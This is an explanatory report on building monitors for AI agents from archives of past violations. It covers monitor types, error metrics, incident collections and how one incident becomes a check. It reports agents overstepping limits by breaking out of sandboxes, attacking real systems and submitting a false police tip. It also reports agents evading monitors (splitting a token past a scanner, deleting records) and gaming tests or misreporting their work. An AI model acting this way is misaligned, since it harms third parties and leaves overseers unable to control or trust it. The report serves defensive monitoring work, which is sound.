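# Building AI behavior monitors from archives of past real violations

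## What is a behavior monitor, and what can it be built from?

An AI behavior monitor is an automated system that reads the record of what an AI system did and flags violations, which are actions that the user, operator or developer had not permitted. AI companies run monitors on coding assistants and other systems that act with little supervision. An obvious way to decide what a monitor should look for is to study an incident archive, a collection of past violations with whatever evidence of each survives. Software engineers have turned old failures into tests for decades, and much of what they learned is relevant to whether the same approach works for AI.

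### Agents and their transcripts

These systems are mostly AI agents. An agent pairs a language model with tools, which are functions that fetch information (reading an email) or change something in the world (making a bank transfer). *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing policies for agents, describes the loop they run in. A control program called the harness sends the model the user's task and the history so far. The model outputs the next tool call, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the history. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete.

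The transcript is the full record of such a session: messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. For example, an agent can end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

Violations often look like diligent work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches", deleted branches on the shared remote server. Another hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Each agent was working on its assigned task but did something the user had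 not authorized, so a monitor needs to see the user's messages as well as the agent's actions.

### During the session or after it

A monitor that works during a session can prevent harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that this matters most for high-stakes actions and irreversible ones, such as payments, deletions and sent messages. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, works this way. File reads and edits inside the project folder run without review, and a language model reviews nearly everything else before it runs. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode brings in the human. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in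 Claude Code*, 2026).

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer, which checks an action only if it would take the agent outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate how often this happens with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7.

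A monitor that judges actions one at a time can miss violations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that a scanner had blocked because its command contained an authentication token. The agent then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them at runtime, so the whole string never appeared in the text being scanned. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

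A monitor that runs after a session ends can't prevent harm in that session, but it can read the complete transcript and doesn't keep a user waiting. In mid-2026, Anthropic had a model regrade coding sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, scoring each on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second score separates violations from harmful actions that users requested.

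### Four forms of monitor

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule in ordinary code. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one that withholds an agent's answer if the answer contains a number that doesn't appear in any tool result. The rule targets wrong answers rather than violations, but it shows how quickly a fixed rule can run. It took a median of 7 microseconds per transcript, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model calls. However, fixed rules are brittle. For example, a rule that checks for a deletion command will miss the same deletion inside a script that the agent writes and then runs.

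A trained classifier is a model fitted to labeled examples of acceptable and unacceptable behavior. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 are trained classifiers that read a policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe". According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), they often remain tied to the categories their developers chose. The guard models in that study had no category for prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file.

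The third form is a general language model with a rubric, meaning written instructions for judging whether a transcript contains a given violation. Auto mode's reviewer, for example, uses more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and guidance on what counts as consent. This form is the easiest to update after an incident because you change it by editing text.

The quality of a monitor that follows a rubric depends heavily on what the rubric's author knew. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe an example in *Hodoscope* from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known software bugs. Some agents had used the command `git log`, which lists a project's history, to find the official repair and copy it. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, a capable model, it rated the action "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem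 only after they gave it the report of the original incident. This is a single example, but it illustrates the main argument for archives, because the model could read the transcript and only lacked the information that this had once been cheating.

A probe does not read text at all. It is a small classifier that takes as input the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing each token (a word or piece of a word). In the simplest version, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline, the probe multiplies each token's activation vector $x_j$ by a learned weight vector $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens:

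$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

The monitor raises a flag when $s$ exceeds a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so the monitor adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also built a cascade that uses the probe's score when it is extreme and calls a language model only for the uncertain middle. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, their probes were built to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, not misconduct by the agent itself. *The Agent Knew* (2026) applies the idea to agents' own unauthorized actions.

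It is less clear how accurate probes are compared with the other forms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes it as known that probes alone are less accurate than language-model classifiers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found the reverse in a narrower setting, where agents either leaked information or refused to. With no more calls flagged, a language model given no examples caught far fewer leaks than the probe did. Probes also take more work to build from an archive, because stored transcripts don't include activations and the builder must run the text through the model again to get them.

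### Three starting points for a check

A check is a single test for one kind of violation, used in a monitor or an evaluation. It can take any of the four forms, and the idea for it can come from three places.

A monitor can be built from a recorded violation. Someone reads what the agent did to those remote branches and writes a check for deletions that exceed the request. A monitor can also be built from a threat that someone anticipates, whether or not it has ever happened. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer largely on synthetic cases of this sort, because the company's real traffic contains too few dangerous situations for a useful measurement. The third source is a written rule about permitted conduct, which requires neither an incident nor an imagined attack. The policy in OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation covers actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations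 and probing for credentials, and each organization can adapt it.

Working monitors mix the three. Auto mode's reviewer applies written rules, and its builders tuned it with examples from real incidents and tested it on both real overreach and 1,000 synthetic data thefts. The starting point still matters because it affects which risks a team prepares for. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 agent incidents, including 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products and 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use. A team that worked only from the demonstrated attacks would prepare mainly for adversaries, but 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm involved no attacker.

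### One incident, two uses

Developers can use the same incident to build an evaluation, which they run before release, and a monitor check, which runs while people use the system. In 2026, OpenAI's long-running model was told to post some results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to post to the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted publicly. The evaluation would put a new model in the same situation and record what it does. The monitor check would flag any session in which an agent publishes somewhere the user has ruled out. Developers can start building the check from the transcript alone, but they need a working copy of the environment for the evaluation.

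OpenAI paused the model after this and similar incidents, then used the incidents for both purposes. It also tested the new safeguards by replay, which means running a model or monitor again on a recorded situation. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor. The result is encouraging but weak evidence of how well the safeguards will work in future, because OpenAI replayed only a small set of situations, all ones in which the model had already misbehaved.

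### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can fail in two ways, and each has its own rate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, define them as follows, where $TP$ counts violations the monitor flags, $FN$ violations it misses, $FP$ harmless transcripts it flags and $TN$ harmless transcripts it passes:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

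Lowering either the false alarm rate or the miss rate usually raises the other. Auto mode's reviewer has two stages: a quick filter, then a slower second look at whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second look cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of overreach, the second look raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. All work with real violations is limited by how few there are. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

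The people who review the flags care most about a third quantity, precision, which is the share of flags that are real violations:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here $m$ is the miss rate, $f$ the false alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of sessions that contain a violation. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses an equivalent formula. The result depends heavily on $\pi$, as an invented example shows. A monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 1% runs on 10,000 sessions.

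| | Violations in 2% of sessions | Violations in 0.02% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a violation | 200 | 2 |
| Violations flagged | 160 | 1.6 (on average) |
| Harmless sessions | 9,800 | 9,998 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 100 |
| Precision | 62% | about 1.6% |

The monitor is the same in both columns. In the first, 62% of flags are real violations, but in the second, a reviewer reads more than sixty flags for each real violation. To reach 62% precision in the second column without catching fewer violations, the builder would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

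Published precision figures therefore mean little without the rate of violations in the test data. Half the samples in AutoMonitor-Bench contain misbehavior, a rate at which the monitor in the example would reach almost 99% precision. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a set of runs, 87% of which had failed, and warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

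If a monitor checks every action, even a small false alarm rate per check adds up over a session. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that with a false alarm rate $p$ per check and $n$ independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 5% per check, that chance is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. In practice, flags tend to cluster in the same sessions, so fewer sessions are flagged than the formula predicts. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, 59% of episodes had at least one flag, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent. Auto mode's 0.4% is a rate per action, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate per session.

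### Two tools from software engineering, and three doubts

A regression test checks that a fault engineers once fixed has not returned, or that a behavior that once worked still works. Engineers rerun it whenever the software changes. Anthropic's teaching material recommends doing the same for agents by writing an evaluation for each incident in live use and keeping it in the test suite permanently.

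A mutant is a copy of a program with a small fault added on purpose to check whether the existing tests detect it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect. A monitor can be tested the same way, by inserting an unauthorized deletion into the transcript of a harmless session and checking whether the monitor flags it.

Both tools are relevant to three doubts about building monitors from past violations. Coverage, the share of future violations that belong to kinds a set of checks can catch, may be low because agents may go wrong in ways that no archive has recorded. A monitor may also overfit, matching the details of old cases so closely that it misses new cases of the same problem. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is later used on, may make a good monitor less accurate as soon as the model or its work changes.

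## What do archives of real AI violations contain, and what do they miss?

A monitor built from past violations can only reflect the ones somebody noticed and recorded. Several public collections exist, and AI companies hold many more cases in their own logs. These archives differ in how their compilers found cases and how much evidence they kept, which affects what a builder can do with each one.

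### Public collections

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct.

METR graded each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or a shutdown. The grades help someone building a monitor because they indicate how hard a check would be to evade. In 25 of the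 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely.

The AI Incident Database is much broader. By 2026 it had indexed more than 1,300 incidents involving AI systems of all kinds, many of them from news reports. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that relying on news reports favors incidents that are novel or emotive, or that cause measurable harm such as a death. A coding agent that quietly disables a test is unlikely to make the news.

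Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers only agents. Its curators add a record only if they can quote a sentence from a supporting source they have retrieved. They record separately whether a real party suffered harm and how the event came to light: as an attack seen in real use, a failure with no attacker, a disclosed vulnerability or a researcher's demonstration. A builder can therefore exclude the demonstrations. This matters because most incidents that cause real harm involve no attacker, as *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found.

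Shaffer Shane and colleagues built their own archive from posts on X. They looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't share, but also accepted cases that showed only the covertness or only the unwanted goal. They began with 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored those on a nine-point scale, and 895 reached 5, the threshold for clear evidence. After merging reports of the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. In the highest-scoring incident, the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, rejected code from an agent, and the agent published a blog post shaming him.

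Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 user reports from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. Its creators warn that the reports are unverified. Each report can have several labels. The most common is overeagerness, at 43%, and the next most common specific label is destructive actions, at 17%. Unauthorized access accounts for 6.6% and test tampering for 1.2%. About 79% of the reports describe negligible or minor harm. Some reports, such as those about flattery, aren't violations in the sense used here.

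All these collections start with someone reporting a problem. In 2026, another group of researchers instead had a language model read 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and the group's own work. The model looked for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens review or monitoring without permission. In the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion. Some agents merged code into a project's main branch without authorization, and some falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

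Because the researchers also counted the sessions without violations, they could calculate a violation rate, which cannot be done with the other collections. However, they could not reliably compare models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

### What companies find in their old logs

Companies can search records that outsiders never see. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January.

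Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, which is fairly good evidence that few similar break-ins remain in those logs. It is much weaker evidence about violations inside a company's own network, such as the deleted branches in Anthropic's incident log, because a scan for internet access isn't designed to find them.

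Searches of this kind also find smaller violations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching webpages

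One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description of the perpetrator. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A monitor that only enforced those instructions could easily have let the tip through. The incident gives monitor builders a case that the rule writers had not anticipated.

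OpenAI has been conducting a similar review. In September 2026 it disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the company found no access to accounts or nonpublic information. Transluce, a research lab, investigated independently and found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of a Department of Education website and failed. It also found activity on other government sites that it could not clearly trace to OpenAI. Outsiders can sometimes see what an agent did to a website, but they usually need the company's logs to tell which agent did it and why.

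### Violations that nobody noticed

The Philadelphia police could not have reported the false tip because the form's notification had gone to spam, and they learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery to September 28, more than two months after the event. If Anthropic had not searched its logs, no archive would contain the case.

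Even a large attack can take time to trace. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

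Archives that rely on users have a narrower version of this problem, since a user has to notice something wrong before posting about it. One of OpenAI's methods for searching old ChatGPT conversations has a similar limit. It uses language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then to judge whether ChatGPT's behavior might have been the cause. This can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, but it is poorly suited to finding a violation the user never discovered.

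The same effect makes one of METR's findings less reassuring. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its cases, because none involved an agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. An agent that succeeded in erasing the evidence would probably not have made the list. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes how some of OpenAI's models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

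When a company uses a monitor to find violations, its archive lacks the ones the monitor misses. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the break-ins it had found. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. However, monitors that read the models' reasoning after the session would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm. An archive built from those monitors alone would have included the other incidents but not that one.

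A new monitor can look better than it is when it is tested on violations that an old monitor caught. If 100 violations occur and the old monitor catches 60, the archive contains only those 60. A new monitor built from the archive might catch 57 of them but only 10 of the 40 that the old monitor missed. Its miss rate would be 5% on the archive but 33% across all 100 violations. To detect the difference, someone has to examine sessions that the old monitor did not flag.

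### What companies choose to publish

A company that knows about a violation still has to decide whether to publish it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

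Less than two weeks after that confirmation, OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Anthropic has also promised regular reports, with criteria for what it will include. These policies should make archives larger, but the companies still choose the criteria.

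Companies that disclose more can also look worse, because counts depend on who publishes, as Enkrypt AI notes, and not on who gets attacked. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its new models, and 3 come from OpenAI's public documents. This doesn't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models.

METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but listed only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. These unusual cases help a builder learn what agents can do, but the unlisted attempts would be more useful for deciding which common violation to catch first.

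### Records without transcripts

Many published records contain little more than a description of the violation. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning or browsing history. METR says the limited information in public sources made its cases harder to grade. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organizations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

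Without a transcript, it can be impossible to tell what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups: how developers built the system, the circumstances it encountered, and the agent's errors of understanding or judgment. If a record shows only that an agent emailed a customer list to an outsider, the agent may have misread the request or followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a document. A monitor would check for the first by comparing the email with the user's request, and for the second by looking for the planted instructions. To distinguish such causes, Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used.

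The missing material also limits testing. A builder can write a rubric from a one-paragraph description, but can't replay the session to see whether the finished monitor would have flagged it. However, the coding-session researchers had whole transcripts, and Anthropic released the transcript from the PyPI incident. On X, links to shared chats lead to long, authentic conversations, but screenshots show only part of a session and can be faked. Screenshots still matter because they can show agents working outside a chat window, which shared-chat links don't cover.

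### Labels that come from a model

Sorting thousands of reports by hand is slow, so most of these archives use language models to label them. In Reward Hacking in the Wild, a classifier assigns the categories, and the public collection includes only reports with a confidence score of at least 0.9. A label with a high confidence score can still be wrong. Also, 43% of the reports are labeled "other misalignment", which gives a builder little idea of what to check for.

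Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested their scoring more thoroughly. Two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' combined score. This is a good result for the model, but it doesn't show that the model judges better than an expert, because combining two people's scores averages out some of their individual errors and makes the combined score easier to match.

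The archive's contents depend on the scoring threshold more than the kappa suggests. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. If the model scored every incident one point too high, 74% of the archive doesn't belong there. The archive may also be missing real cases, because the researchers told the model to choose the lower score when unsure.

METR relied less on a model, using a Claude Opus 4.7 grader only to rank cases within their tiers. But seven of the cases involved Opus 4.7, so the model was grading its own conduct in those.

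### Why the counts can't be added or read as trends

The archives count different things, as the table shows.

| Archive | Entries | What one entry is | How it gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 44 | An incident | METR selects it from tests, public documents or company submissions |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 | An event, after merging duplicates | Someone posts about it on X and a model scores it 5 or more |
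| Reward Hacking in the Wild | 3,607 | A user's report | Someone posts it and a classifier labels it with high confidence |
| The coding-session study | 8,600 | A session, with or without a violation | It belongs to one of two sets of sessions |
| Anthropic's log search | 4 | An incident, sometimes spanning several runs | Two automated scans flag it |

A single event can produce different counts. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions on the real internet that the testers had not permitted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43. Digital Trends reports that the institute counted 17 unauthorized actions by that model. An archive of incidents might list the whole episode once. Anthropic's own four incidents consisted of seven runs, because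 Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four of those runs.

Adding the totals would also count some events more than once. METR's list includes cases from Anthropic's system cards, and Enkrypt AI's curators look for leads in other incident databases.

Trends within one archive are hard to interpret as well. The number of violations it records, $C$, is a product of four quantities:

$$C = N \times \pi \times d \times r$$

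Here $N$ is the number of sessions, $\pi$ the share that contain a violation, $d$ the share of those that someone detects, and $r$ the share of detected cases that reach the archive. Only a rise in $\pi$ means agents are misbehaving more often.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed their initial screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of the subject does not explain the whole increase. But they did not know how many agent sessions took place, and the archive cannot exclude an explanation in which agents misbehaved no more often. To use invented figures, the count would also rise 4.9-fold if sessions doubled, the detection rate rose 1.4-fold and the share of detected cases that people posted rose 1.75-fold.

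Publication dates can also mislead. Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins between July and September 2026, though one had happened in January. A chart by publication date would show a sudden burst of incidents caused by a change in the search for them.

### Will reporting laws fill the gaps?

Laws now require companies to report some incidents, mainly severe ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers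 of such models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state.

These laws will probably add only a few cases to the archives that builders can use. Most of the violations described here are much less serious than the deaths, serious damage or catastrophic risks that the laws mainly address. The reports go to authorities, which don't have to publish them in full. A company also can't report what it hasn't discovered, so someone would still have to search the logs to find a case like the Philadelphia tip.

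## How is a past violation turned into a working check?

To build a check from a single violation found in the logs, someone has to keep the evidence, work out the cause, decide which rule the agent broke and choose how widely to apply that rule. They then test the check on harmless sessions as well as on the original incident. OpenAI took most of these steps in 2026 with a model that had misbehaved during internal use.

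### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI then allowed limited use of the model inside the company and monitored what it did.

One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it broke out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. This model used the contest's required format, a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code), and opened number 287. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

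OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behavior. The company paused access and made four changes:

- It wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had been worse at this in long sessions.
- It built its whole-session monitor, partly in response to the agent that had got past a scanner. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
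- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behavior in real use. This is limited evidence for building tests from past violations, because the company published no figures and changed several things at once.

### Keeping the evidence and finding the cause

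The transcript is the most important thing to keep, but it isn't enough. Stanley argues in *Incident Agents, Pattern Cards, and the Broken Flow from AI Failures* that incident records should also state which model was involved, which tools and data it used, which safeguards were active and what the user wanted. Without these details, it is hard to notice that five incidents in different systems are the same problem. For the pull request, OpenAI would also need a copy of the sandbox as it was, including the vulnerability, because nobody can replay the incident in the repaired version.

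The cause of a violation is often less obvious than the violation itself. The model may have lost track of the instruction about Slack after hours of work, or it may have given the contest's rules priority. A builder can investigate by resampling, which means editing the saved transcript at a chosen point and running the model from there many times.

Anthropic used resampling to study its models' break-ins. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to that of its fictional target. The model acted against the company in about 69% of continuations from the unedited transcript. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. This suggests that the model's main mistake was assuming it had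 permission. A check based on this incident should therefore look for evidence that someone authorized the target, not just for signs that the target is real.

Resampling also showed that an instruction can quickly lose its effect. Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded a malicious package, which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A monitor for long sessions therefore needs to keep track of the user's restrictions, even if the agent read them hours ago.

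These experiments are limited because an edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and a model that continues from a transcript full of misconduct may misbehave partly because of that earlier misconduct. Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. A builder doesn't need to find the cause in training, because a check for unpermitted publication works regardless of why the model published.

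### Stating the rule

In OpenAI's case, the model broke the user's instruction about where the results could go. "Don't post to GitHub" is a poor description of the rule, because posting to GitHub is usually fine. The rule also has to specify what happens when a website or file gives a conflicting instruction.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, use a format with five fields that handles this well. They fill in the fields from a recorded failure, and only if the action, its outcome and the supporting evidence are all visible in the record. The pull request might look like this:

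| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| When | The user has said where results may be posted |
| Do not | Post them anywhere else, even if a website or file says to |
| Unless | The user has approved the other place |
| Instead | Post in the approved place and tell the user about the conflicting instruction |
| Apply at | Any action that sends content out of the sandbox |

The "unless" field is easy to forget, since an incident only shows the case in which the exception didn't apply.

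Sometimes nobody had stated a rule. In the break-ins, Claude's prompts included a statement that it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). It also asks them to give the same boundaries to the monitor, which would otherwise have to infer what the agent was allowed to do.

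This also affects which violations a check can find. In the study of 8,600 coding sessions, one user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion. The researchers suspect this is because those sessions included explicit rules for code review. Agents working for other users may have skipped just as many sensible precautions without breaking a written rule.

### How general should the check be?

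A builder can write checks of very different breadth from the same pull request.

| The check flags | It would miss | It would wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| A pull request to the NanoGPT contest | The same results sent to any other project | A contest entry that the user asked for |
| A pull request to any public project | Results posted on a forum or uploaded as a file | Any open-source contribution that a user asked for |
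| Anything published on a public website | Results posted to an internal wiki when the user had said only Slack | Software releases, blog posts and other publishing that users asked for |
| Anything published outside the channel the user named | Private data published when the user had named no channel | A post to a second channel, if the monitor overlooks the user's approval |

From the first row to the third, the check catches more violations but also flags more legitimate work. The check in the last row avoids much of this tradeoff by comparing the destination with the user's instruction. It catches the post to the internal wiki and passes the software release that the user requested. The pull request was a violation because its destination didn't match the user's instruction, and its being on GitHub was incidental.

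This check is harder to run. Ordinary code can recognize most pull requests, but a language model has to read the session to work out which channel the user named. The check also misses some violations that the simpler checks catch, such as an agent publishing a customer's private data when the user never mentioned a channel. A sensible design would use a simple rule to find anything leaving the sandbox, then have a language model compare it with the user's instructions and look for private material.

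A check can go further and flag any action that ignores a user's restriction. OpenAI's whole-session monitor works at roughly this level. Such a check could also catch the agent that deleted remote branches, but it leaves nearly all the judgment to the model that runs it.

Models that write their own checks make some too narrow and others too vague. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a model wrote safety rules for a simulated household robot. One rule covered putting a metal fork in a microwave, so it could miss other dangerous objects. Another was that a microwave may cause a fire hazard, which doesn't identify what the robot did wrong and is likely to cause false alarms.

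A single check can be both too narrow and too broad. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by coding agents in a personal project. One fix was a script that blocked `git reset --hard`, a command that discards unsaved work. The script looked for "reset" immediately after "git", so it missed the same command with an option in between. It also blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command. Both errors happened because the script matched text without checking what the command would do.

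As an archive grows, the builder also has to combine checks. Dai and Wang reduced 461 recorded failures to 15 rules. They replaced a specific rule with a general one only if the general rule covered the same cases without restricting additional legitimate work. New rules can contradict old ones. For example, one rule might block all public pull requests while another allows those a user requested. *VEPA* (2026) represents each rule as a formal condition with a decision attached, so software can search for rules that give opposite decisions on the same action. Its method is also meant to preserve the decisions that the old rules got right.

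### Adding harmless look-alikes

The builder needs to test the check on harmless sessions that resemble the incident, because a check that flags every session would also catch every past violation. For the pull request, these sessions might include a user who asks for a public contest entry, a user who first says "only Slack" and later approves GitHub, and an agent that drafts a pull request but asks before submitting it. The second is particularly useful because it tests the exception.

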